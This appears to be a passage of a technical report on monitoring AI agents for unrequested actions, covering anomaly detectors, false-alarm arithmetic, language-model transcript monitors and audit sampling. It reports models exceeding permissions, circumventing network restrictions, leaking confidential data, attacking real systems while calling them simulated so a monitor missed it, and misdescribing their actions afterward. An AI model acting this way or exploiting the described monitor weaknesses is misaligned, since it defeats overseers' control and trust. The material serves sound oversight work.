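Advani (2026) compared Trajectory Guard, a sequence model built for agents, with simpler methods. The simpler methods converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings over the whole run. Averaging hides a single odd step, which makes up only a tenth of the average in a ten-step run. Trajectory Guard processes the steps in order. It learns to reconstruct normal sequences, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual one. It also learns whether a sequence suits the task description, so it goes beyond anomaly detection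 by making some use of the request.

### Results on language-model agents

The studies in the table below test these methods on agents. Pathak and colleagues recorded runs of a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and described each run with 16 features. Advani had a language model insert one to three invalid steps into valid plans, such as a search for new apps during a job about phone contracts. *AegisUI* (2026) covers tampering with the user interfaces that agents generate. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that a method flags. For the first two studies, it is calculated from their published precision, recall and test-set sizes.

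| Study | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | XGBoost, trained on labeled normal and anomalous runs | 97% | 0.4% |
| Pathak and colleagues | SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs | 96% | 3.3% |
| Pathak and colleagues | Isolation forest | 97% | 23% |
| Advani | Trajectory Guard | 91% | About 5% |
| Advani | Isolation forest on averaged steps | 70% | About 78% |
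| *AegisUI* | Random forest, trained on labeled examples | 74% | 0.5% |
| *AegisUI* | Autoencoder, which looks for large reconstruction errors | 74% | 6.5% |

The isolation forest does poorly in both studies, and the lowest false-alarm rates come from methods that learned from labeled anomalies. Few companies have such labels. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much labels help. They had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles, in which software can check every step, and tested 25 detectors on part of the 5,200 runs they collected. The best detector without labels reached an AUC of 0.60, slightly better than guessing, and the best with full labels reached 0.88.

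Most of the anomalies in these studies are not unrequested actions. Pathak and colleagues labeled a run anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the expected path, or called any agent or tool more than once. Loops and errors make a run longer, which is easy to detect from counts. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous test runs, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The misses included short runs in which the agent took a wrong path without looping or causing an error. These runs are probably the closest in the data to an agent taking an unrequested action.

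*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the detection of unnecessary steps more directly. Its dataset contains more than 63,000 runs, half of them altered. About a third of the alterations added unnecessary steps without changing the outcome. Small language models with no special training caught between 28% and 70% of all the altered runs. One of these models missed a repeated cleaning action in a household task, apparently because the agent still reached its goal. A model trained on examples caught 82%, but its training data contained the same types of alteration as the test data.

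### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when the actions it is looking for are rare. Suppose a company has a log of one million actions, 100 of which are unrequested. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal actions. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. In general:

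precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Half of the flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged just 90 normal actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%. Improving recall would help far less. If the detector caught all 100 unrequested actions but kept its 1% false-alarm rate, only 1% of its flags would be correct.

Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detection system can be. His example was a small computer network with one million log records a day and two attacks, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. If recall fell to 70%, the share would still be 58%. He also cited research on the operators of power stations and factories suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its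 alerts are false.

High precision in a published test can therefore be misleading. XGBoost's precision on the stock-market runs was 99.8%, but 62% of those runs were anomalous. If one run in 10,000 were anomalous, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of less than 3%. That estimate is uncertain because the 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from a single false alarm among about 271 normal runs. A false-alarm rate of 0.009% would mean one false alarm in about 11,000 normal cases, far more cases than any study in the table included.

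A company can reduce the problem by scoring whole runs instead of single actions. If the million actions belong to 20,000 runs of 50 actions each, and the 100 unrequested actions are all in different runs, prevalence rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate per run would then produce 90 correct flags and 199 false ones, a precision of 31%. But keeping false alarms to 1% of runs is harder than keeping them to 1% of actions, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of actions at random would flag about 40% of normal 50-action runs.

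Another way is to check every flag with a second method. If the second method also keeps 90% of real cases and 1% of false ones, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones remain, a precision of 45%. This assumes the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both may well flag the same harmless runs. Ma and colleagues found that detectors based on language models cost about 100 times as much as conventional ones, which is a good reason to use the conventional ones first.

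Reviewers can also rank the flags and check as many as they have time for. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend judging a fraud detector by the cases investigators can examine. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of that day's 50 compromised cards. Precision is 40%, which is 80% of the maximum possible, because with only 50 compromised cards, precision could not exceed 50%.

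### How often monitoring finds unrequested actions

The example's prevalence of 100 in a million, or 0.01%, is close to published figures. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, according to automated monitoring done after the fact, the model started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended in fewer than 0.01% of completions during internal use. The card gives the same upper limit for the model's attempts to get around restrictions. The system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, also puts such actions below 0.01% of monitored completions.

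More serious behavior was rarer. Monitoring found clear dishonesty in fewer than two in a million completions, and no clear-cut cases in the final version of Mythos Preview. Unauthorized data transfers also occurred in fewer than two in a million. In those cases, the model put confidential information on web pages to show it to employees, but outsiders could open the pages too.

Rates were higher in training, where the model often faced tasks it could not easily complete. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, and its review tool flagged the model for expanding its own access in about 0.2% of episodes. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These rates are per episode, not per completion.

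The number of real cases that a monitor finds is only a lower bound on the number that occurred. Anthropic notes that the attempts it detected to bypass restrictions were never subtle. The model may have made no subtle attempts, or the monitor may have missed them, and the count would be the same either way.

Someone has to confirm a monitor's flags before the number of flags can be used to estimate how often a model misbehaves. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.009% would flag about 0.009% of completions even if the model had done nothing wrong, so the raw count is not even a lower bound on misbehaviour.

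### Lessons from card fraud

For decades, banks have searched huge logs for rare events. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and described three difficulties that companies monitoring agents also face.

In card fraud detection, labels arrive late. Investigators check a few suspicious payments each day, but the bank learns about many other frauds only when customers dispute them. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank treats it as genuine. This assumption is fairly reasonable for cards, because customers receive statements. It would be a poor one for agents, because most requesters never see a list of what the agent did. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, so a one-month rule would have labeled it normal. Companies could send requesters a short statement of every payment,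 message and change made in their name.

Investigators also label only the cases the detector flagged. A detector trained on those labels gets better at recognizing the kinds of fraud it already finds but learns little about the rest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard statistical correction that gives more weight to labeled cases resembling ordinary payments, but found that it was not effective. They instead trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the later, more complete labels, and averaged their estimates. A company that uses AI agents has no equivalent of the later labels unless it also checks a random sample of unflagged runs.

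The third is that behavior changes. Customers shop differently at holidays, and criminals adopt new methods. An agent's behavior can change overnight, when a company or its supplier replaces the underlying model. Ma and colleagues gave five models the same puzzles and found that each failed in its own way. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle to work on, while GPT-5.4 did about a third of the time. But when they had to pick out a clue among distractions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 46% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 98%. A detector trained on the normal behavior of one of these models would have the wrong baseline for the other.

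Ma and colleagues describe old traces as "expiring" when the model changes. The AUC of one detector varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the runs, although detectors trained on labeled anomalies were steadier. Changes to the surrounding software cause similar problems. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists logs that change with software updates among the main challenges for traditional detectors. A company should keep a separate baseline for each model version and, after an update, review more runs by hand until it has enough normal runs to build a new baseline.

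### When every copy of an agent does the same thing

Building a new baseline can also make an unrequested action look normal. Suppose a model update causes a support agent to add a $25 goodwill credit to nearly every refund. On the first day, the detector flags almost every refund. The engineers know about the update, assume the old baseline is out of date, and retrain the detector on the new runs. The detector then stops flagging the refunds, even though the agent is still adding credits that nobody requested.

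After retraining, a sequence model might assign 98% probability to a credit following a refund. For an isolation forest, the runs with credits would lie in the densest part of the data. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proved that the method is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points, but a run with thousands of near-identical neighbors is not isolated. The run most likely to be flagged would be one in which the agent issued the refund and did nothing else.

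Comparing the agent with other copies of the same model would not help either. In peer group analysis, banks group customers with similar profiles and look for payments that are unusual for the group. This works because customers mostly make their own decisions. Five hundred clerks would be unlikely to start giving away credits in the same week, but 500 copies of one model could easily do so. The company needs to compare the agent with something other than its copies.

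The company can also compare the model with an earlier version by giving both the same past requests and counting how often each type of action occurs. If the old version added a credit to 3% of refunds and the new one adds it to 98%, the change is obvious. The test needs simulated tools, or customers would receive their refunds again. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, running it on a week of real prompts from internal coding agents before allowing wider internal use. Anthropic later judged that these 24-hour checks had not tested the model enough on long tasks, and the most concerning behavior appeared only during the monitored internal use that followed. This comparison will also miss any behavior that both versions share.

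Reviewers can compare an agent's logs with records of people doing the same job. If clerks added a credit to 4% of refunds and the agent adds one to 98%, the difference needs explaining. The comparison should focus on payments, messages and changed records, because an agent may have harmless working habits that no clerk had, such as opening an order six times. The clerks' records go out of date as prices and policies change, but a company could keep them current by having people handle a small random share of the requests.

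Reviewers can compare the agent's recorded actions with the effects the task should have had. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 refund requests in a day, and company policy allows a credit only when a delivery was late. If the shipping records show 40 late deliveries but the accounts show 980 credits, at least 940 credits, worth $23,500, are unexplained. This bulk reconciliation requires only a general idea of what the requests were for, and it works even when the unrequested action has become common. It is much worse at finding isolated cases, because one deleted account would hardly affect the day's totals. An outlier score or a sequence model is more likely to find that deletion.

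## Having a language model read the transcripts

An outlier score can flag a run in which an agent deleted a customer's account, but it cannot show whether the customer had asked for the deletion. Someone has to read the request and compare it with what the agent did. People can do this for a few dozen runs a day but not for thousands, so AI developers now use language models for most of the reading.

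### From a first pass to a human reader

Monitoring of this kind usually has three stages. A simple filter or small model checks every transcript and flags anything that might matter. A stronger model reads the flagged transcripts and discards most of the false alarms. A person then reads the remaining transcripts and decides which flags are correct.

Anthropic reviews the agents it uses internally in roughly this way, but uses a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the first stage. A second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach human researchers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report reading it for the cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. At that time, only about half of the text from Anthropic's agent tools passed through this monitor. By September, Anthropic said its offline monitoring, its term for review by a model after the fact, covered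 nearly all internal use of agents.

The first stage can be simple if the action leaves a known trace. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, it first scanned for signs such as public web addresses. That left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to read. A goodwill credit that nobody requested leaves no such trace, so finding one requires a model that can follow what happened.

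A small model may be good enough for a first pass. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe runs that were identical up to one action. Its accuracy averaged 83% across three collections of completed runs, the same as GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI. Before this training, the model scored 70.5%. In a log where nearly every run is harmless, though, most of the runs it flagged would still be harmless, so a stronger model has to check them.

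The first stage also limits what the later ones can find. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and 1,000 of them contain an unrequested action. The small model flags 20,000 transcripts, including 800 of the real cases. The stronger model keeps 1,200 of those, including 720 real cases, and the people who read them make no mistakes. Recall is 72%. A perfect second model could raise it only to 80%, because the other 200 cases never reached it. A company should therefore set the first stage to flag too many transcripts rather than too few, and let the stronger model filter out the false positives.

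### What the monitor needs to see

A monitor needs the request in the requester's own words, the standing instructions, any limits on scope, and every tool call with its arguments and results. If a sub-agent carried out the action, the monitor also needs the parent run, as a human reviewer would.

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, measured how much each kind of context helps. They used 100 runs in which agents attempted hacking tasks. Each task was designed so that the most direct route crossed a boundary stated in the request, such as an instruction not to touch a particular computer. Five penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, labeled all 4,897 tool calls and judged 7.7% of them to be out of scope. Eight language models then judged the same calls with five different amounts of context.

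The study summarizes accuracy with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both are high. The experts disagreed among themselves on 12% of calls, and when Caldwell and colleagues scored each expert against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78. The best model was GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Its results were:

| What GLM-5.2 saw besides the call itself | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
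|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules only | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | $0.79 |
| Rules and the user's request | 40% | 79% | 0.53 | $1.38 |
| The above and earlier tool calls | 50% | 87% | 0.64 | $3.22 |
| The above and summaries of the results | 51% | 86% | 0.64 | $4.81 |
| The whole run so far, with reasoning text | 53% | 86% | 0.66 | $6.01 |

The request made by far the biggest difference. The median recall of the eight models was 0.5% without it, but every model caught at least 60% of violations with it. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94%, although it flagged 19% of all calls to do so.

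More context did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of violations when it saw only the rules and the request, but 43% when it also saw the earlier tool calls. With the tool calls, it flagged less often and its precision rose from 42% to 58%. GPT-5.4-mini got worse on both measures. A company should therefore test several amounts of context on cases it has already judged.

ScopeJudge tests whether models can judge a call before it takes effect, so the models were not shown the call's result or anything that followed. A reviewer reading the transcript afterward has both and might do better. If an agent's request for a file fails and the agent then tries a colleague's account, the second attempt makes the purpose of the first clearer. But precision would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where far fewer than 7.7% of calls are out of scope.

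### Questions for the monitor

A monitor that has to answer "Did the agent do anything wrong?" may give only a general impression. Narrower questions produce answers that somebody can check. A company could start with these:

1. Which actions changed, sent, bought or deleted something, and which opened sensitive records? Give the log entry for each.
2. Which words in the request or standing instructions account for each action? Quote them, or write "none."
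3. If the answer is "none," could the agent have finished the task without the action?
4. If the task needed the action, did it stay within the systems, data and limits that the request allowed?
5. Did the agent meet an error, a refusal or a missing permission? What did it do next?
6. Which record, other than the agent's own account, shows that the action took effect?
7. Did the agent tell the requester about the action?
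8. Is each action explained, unexplained or impossible to judge? What evidence would settle the doubtful ones?

The second question is the most useful because the monitor has to quote the words in the request that account for the action. Nothing in "Book me a train to Boston for Tuesday's meeting" accounts for canceling the hotel room. An ordinary program can also check that the quoted words appear in the request and that the log entries exist, which catches anything the monitor made up.

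The option "impossible to judge" matters because even experts disagree about scope. Without it, a monitor has to guess in unclear cases, and a person who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which are guesses. The company should also tell the monitor to treat everything in the transcript as evidence and never as instructions, because it may contain a prompt injection.

### Using a program where the record can settle the matter

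Some of these questions don't need a language model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) follow a useful rule for dividing the work in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They studied whether skills, which are reusable instructions for ordinary tasks, make agents more likely to act on harmful requests, so they had to identify the runs in which an agent had broken a safety rule.

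The study used fixed, rule-based checks when a tool's arguments, its result or a change in the system could settle the question. It used a language model as a judge when the answer depended on what the request or the action meant. The judge received the request, the visible history, the tool arguments and a description of the risk in that task, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, the skills or any indication of whether the agent had received skills. Only actions the agent had carried out counted.

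In the refund example, a program can confirm that the agent issued a $25 credit and that ticket 9032 belongs to a different customer, but deciding whether "resolve this customer's problem" covers a credit takes judgment. When a company compares two versions of an agent, hiding the version from the judging model is also good practice, because labeling one version as new may bias the model toward reporting a difference.

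The study also illustrates why a monitor should check an agent's actions as well as the outcome of the run. In 50 runs, an agent that had behaved safely without skills took an unsafe action when given them. In 24 of those runs, the agent never completed the harmful task, so checking only the outcome would have missed the unsafe action.

Zhang and colleagues left runs out of their violation rates if the judge could not resolve them and nothing else showed a violation. Doing the same can distort a company's figures. If 1,000 runs include 10 confirmed violations and 40 unresolved cases, leaving out the unresolved cases gives a rate of about 1%, but the true rate could be from 1% to 5%. A company should have a person review such cases and report how many remain unresolved.

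### Anthropic's test of its own monitor

The best evidence for withholding the agent's reasoning comes from an assessment Anthropic published on September 9, 2026. Anthropic ran its offline monitor on three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had built the monitor mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

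In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and the results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions.

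The monitor also flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, so its reasoning text did not contain the same excuse.

The third incident involved an internal research model. The monitor caught the incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning text identified the harm it was causing. The monitor flagged none of the user messages, tool calls or results. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have been enough to show that any harm had occurred.

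These percentages count actions, not incidents, and three incidents are too few to estimate recall. But they show that the same text can hide one incident and reveal another, so a company should run each review twice, once with the reasoning text and once without it. Comparing the two verdicts also tells a person what to look for:

| With reasoning text | Without it | What a person should check |
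|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Whether the request accounts for the action |
| No flag | Flag | Whether the agent's stated excuse is true |
| Flag | No flag | Whether an independent log confirms what the agent wrote |
| No flag | No flag | Nothing, unless the run falls into a random sample |

The monitor's instructions should also state that an agent's reasoning text may be good evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but cannot establish a fact about the outside world or grant permission. If a support agent writes "this is a test account, so a credit is harmless," the monitor should look for a record that the account is a test account, and treat the credit as unexplained if it finds none.

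People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements.

### The declining value of reasoning text

In 2025, reading a model's reasoning looked like one of the more promising ways to oversee it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a model reasons in human language, overseers may notice an intention to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses some misbehavior and that the ability to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more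 effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

More recent work suggests that this advantage is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For example, newer models can do harder work without writing out their reasoning. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

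OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how much control they have over what they write in it. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Later training, including training on text produced by other models, could increase their control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

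Innocent-looking reasoning is a smaller problem for finding unrequested actions than for finding hidden motives. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If an agent cancels a hotel room, the booking system shows the cancellation whatever the agent wrote, and a reviewer can compare it with the manager's message without knowing the agent's motive. Such reasoning is a bigger problem when the action also looks ordinary, such as opening a file that the task might or might not have required.

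Many companies never had the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models gave customers summaries of the reasoning in May 2026, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may omit the sentence that a reviewer needed. Companies without the full text already depend on tool calls, results and independent logs, and should make those records as complete as possible.

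Asking the agent afterward is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. AISI used a language model to read the full reasoning and actions of agents in its hacking tests and label actions that went out of scope or broke a rule. When questioned, the agents described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Even when they acknowledged an action, they often presented it as permitted. An agent's answer may help a reviewer understand how it interpreted the request, but a denial is not enough reason to close a case.

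### Finding the step that went wrong

A monitor can correctly decide that something in a run was wrong and still point to the wrong action. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, April 2026) tests monitors on both detecting a failure and locating it, using runs where nobody had attacked or misled the agent. The benchmark sorts failures into five categories. One, framed as the question "Did the user authorize this action?", covers agents that act beyond what the user authorized. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels and the agent books one.

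Most of the 596 runs are artificial. Wang and colleagues described 30 settings, such as banking, travel booking and office work, and had a model produce a task and a plausible safe run for each. For the risky runs, a model proposed places where the agent could go wrong, and the researchers altered one to three of them and rewrote the run to match. Three people then reviewed 1,147 candidates, and the final set contains only those that all three accepted. Another 60 runs, half of them risky, are reconstructions based on patterns from audits of real office agents.

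Several strong models scored above 80 out of 100 at deciding whether a run was risky, measured by the average of the F1 scores for risky and safe runs. Locating the risky step was much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at detection, 46 at finding the step and its general category, and 36 at finding the step and its exact type, a task on which no model reached 37. Safety models released as ready-made filters did poorly even at detection when Wang and colleagues ran them with the filters' original instructions.

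The scoring was also generous in accepting any step within three of the right one, a window of seven steps in runs that averaged 24. But the model also had to name the right type of failure, and people may reasonably disagree about whether an unconfirmed payment was an unauthorized action or a skipped check.

HINTBench probably makes detection look easier than it is in a company's logs. Three-quarters of its artificial runs are risky, and it excludes every candidate on which the reviewers disagreed. It also excludes errors without serious consequences, so its scores are little evidence of how well a model detects small extra actions such as a $25 credit. The scores combine all five categories, so a model may be better or worse at noticing unauthorized actions than its overall score suggests.

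A human reviewer should treat a monitor's flag as a reason to look at the run, since the flag may not identify the right action. If the monitor flags step 14 for an unauthorized booking, the reviewer should read the surrounding steps and check every change in the run against the request.

### Long transcripts

Real runs can be far longer than the ones in these tests. The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and some contained more than 1,800 actions. Even if such a transcript fits within a model's input limit, the request may be hundreds of pages away from the action that the model has to compare with it. Smaller models lost accuracy over much shorter distances in the tests by Alamdari and colleagues.

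A company can divide a long transcript into overlapping sections and give the monitor the request and standing instructions with each one. With sections of 50 actions that overlap by 10, a run of 1,800 actions produces 45 sections. The sections overlap because an agent may run into a refusal at the end of one and work around it at the start of the next.

A monitor that only reads the transcript in sections would still miss unrequested actions that look normal separately. If an agent refunds order 4417 at step 30 and again at step 900, each refund seems to match the request. The monitor should therefore keep a running list of every change, message and sensitive lookup, much like the ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues tested, and review the complete list at the end.

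In ScopeJudge, adding summaries of tool results raised GLM-5.2's cost by half but its F1 by only 0.002. The same money would be better spent letting the monitor open the full results it needs, such as the hotel's reply to a cancellation.

### Judges from the same model family

AI developers often build monitors from their own models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. They argue that outside evaluators should test whether these monitors cover every use, can detect misbehavior and deserve trust.

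A monitor from the same family as the agent may treat the same behavior as normal. If training has taught both models that a generous credit is good customer service, the monitor may not flag 980 credits in a day. It may also judge text written by a similar model too favorably. Caldwell and colleagues raise this possibility because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini each judged some of their own runs. The overlap was small, and the researchers did not measure whether it affected the results.

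Anthropic's test involved the same overlap, since one Claude model was monitoring others, but shared training probably doesn't fully explain the failure. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier parts of the run, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognize that the systems were real. Removing the agent's argument helped in this case, even though the reviewer was the same model.

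A monitor from another developer is still worth having, at least for the second stage or for a sample of runs. A person can review cases where the two monitors disagree. The main drawback is that sending transcripts to a second company exposes more private data. Running a downloadable model in-house avoids this, and GLM-5.2's result in ScopeJudge suggests that such a model need not be worse than a proprietary one.

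### Cost per million transcripts

Providers charge for text by the token, a unit of roughly three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a company has a million transcripts that average 50,000 tokens, a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens, and a strong one costs $5. Having the strong model read everything would cost $250,000. With the three-stage arrangement described earlier, the costs would be:

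| Stage | Transcripts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Strong model | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| People, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour | 1,200 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $22,000 |

If reasoning text makes up half of each transcript, a second reading without it would add about $5,000 for the two models, plus the cost of checking any extra flags. That is a modest price for catching a case like Mythos 5. The estimate excludes the monitors' output, which costs more per token but is usually much shorter than the transcript.

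Checking every action separately is far more expensive. The runs in ScopeJudge averaged 49 tool calls, so checking each call would cost about $158,000 per million runs using GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier tool calls, or about $864,000 using Claude Opus 4.8 with the full context. Much of that cost comes from resending the history with each new call, which a live blocker has to do but a post hoc reviewer does not.

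The cheapest monitor can also create the most work. Qwen3.6-35B, another downloadable model, would cost about $38,000 per million runs if given only the rules and the request. But it flagged 16% of calls in ScopeJudge, or nearly eight per run, and about six in ten of those flags were wrong. A stronger model or a person would then have to read almost every run again, and a company that compared only the models' prices would overlook that cost.

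## Auditing a sample by hand

A company that uses a language model to read transcripts needs to know how often the model is right, and the usual check is to have people judge some of the same material. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a model decide whether claims in coding agents' final reports matched the agents' logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, but the human check supported only 36%. The model's verdicts and the human check agreed on 56% of the claims, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

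Human labels can also show where a method goes wrong. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to detect agents that went beyond a harmless request, for example by deleting a backup of login credentials while tidying a folder. When people relabeled 50 of the runs, they found that the rules had caught every real case, with a precision of 76%. All the false alarms came from one of the 24 types of scenario, so the researchers knew which rule to repair.

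People can also find out what the requester meant. A colleague of the manager in the Boston example might know that the manager never takes the last train home, a fact that no log contains. Sometimes a reader can only tell that the evidence is missing. People labeling samples for *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act when they notice a risk, found four samples with no clear user request, which the researchers dropped.

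### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share p of all runs contains an unrequested action, and a reviewer reads n runs chosen at random. Each run has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in 1,000 is affected, the reviewer has to read 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a case. If one in 10,000 is affected, the number rises to 29,956.

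Few companies could read that many runs. Even with a model's list of suspected errors beside the transcript, people labeling runs for *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human judgments on agents' errors, took about 20 minutes for each customer-service run and 30 for each data-analysis run. At 20 minutes each, 2,995 runs would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, and 29,956 would take about five years.

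Long runs are slow to read by hand. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, averaged 65,100 tokens. That is about 49,000 words, or more than three hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The researchers considered this too slow and had a model suggest where to look. Reviewers working by hand can read only a small random sample, which is useful for measuring common behavior but unlikely to include an action that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

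A sample with no cases still sets an upper limit on prevalence. By the rule of three, if a reviewer reads n runs and finds no cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. The rule follows from the formula above because, when p is small, the chance of finding no cases is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A reviewer who finds no cases in 300 runs can say that prevalence is probably below 1%. At a company with 100,000 runs a month, that still allows for nearly 1,000 cases a month.

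The rule assumes that the reader recognizes every case, which is optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault did not trigger the visible checks, participants caught and fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). These were software faults, and the participants were trying to finish a task rather than audit one, so the figure may not apply to log review. If a reader recognizes a share r of cases, the upper limit becomes 3/(rn). With r at 39%, finding nothing in 300 runs would put the limit at about 2.5%, and a reader would need to check about 7,600 runs instead of 2,995 for a 95% chance of noticing an action that occurs in one run in 1,000.

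ISA 530, the international auditing standard on sampling, distinguishes two risks. A larger sample reduces sampling risk, which is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking everything would. It does not reduce non-sampling risk, which includes failing to recognize an error in plain view.

### Choosing the sample

Suppose a company had 100,000 agent runs last month. The agent made a payment or deleted something in 2,000 of them, and 80 of those (4%) contain an unrequested action. So do 196 of the other 98,000 runs (0.2%). The true prevalence is 276 runs, or about 0.28%, but the company does not know this. Its reviewers have time to read 1,000 runs.

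| How they choose the 1,000 runs | Payment and deletion runs read | Cases expected | Share of the sample affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | About 3 | 0.28% |
| 500 from each group | 500 | 21 | 2.1% |
| Payments and deletions only | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The random sample is the simplest to interpret, but it includes only 20 of the runs that could do the most harm. A stratified sample, which takes 500 runs from each group, finds seven times as many cases, but its raw result of 2.1% overstates how common these cases are by a factor of more than seven.

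The correction is to weight each group by its real size. In the payment and deletion group, reviewers found 20 cases in 500 runs, which implies 80 in 2,000. In the other group, they found 1 in 500, which implies 196 in 98,000. The total is 276, the right answer. In general, with N runs in all, N₁ in the first group, n₁ of those read and x₁ cases found among them:

prevalence = (N₁/N) × (x₁/n₁) + (N₂/N) × (x₂/n₂) + …

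The weighted estimate is unbiased but imprecise. Each ordinary run the reviewers read counts as 196 runs, so the one case they found in that group makes up most of the total. If they had found none there, the estimate would have been 80 cases, and if they had found two, it would have been 472. One case in 500 is consistent with a true rate from 0.005% to 1.1%, or between about 5 and 1,100 cases among the ordinary runs. The company should report that range along with the estimate.

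A risk-weighted sample goes further and gives each run its own chance of selection, which might rise with the amount of money the agent moved. Auditors often choose invoices this way. Each finding counts as 1 divided by the run's chance of selection, so a case counts as 2 if its run had a 50% chance and as 200 if its run had a 0.5% chance. This works well if the risk score is good, but if it is poor, unrequested actions will turn up in runs with low scores, and each one will change the estimate by a large amount.

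The last row of the table cannot be corrected, because the reviewers read no ordinary runs. This is why ISA 530 requires every item to have a chance of selection. Reviewers can still choose runs deliberately when they only want to find cases or learn how an agent behaves. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests runs that contain error messages, nearly reached their length limit, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Reviewers should keep those findings out of the prevalence estimate.

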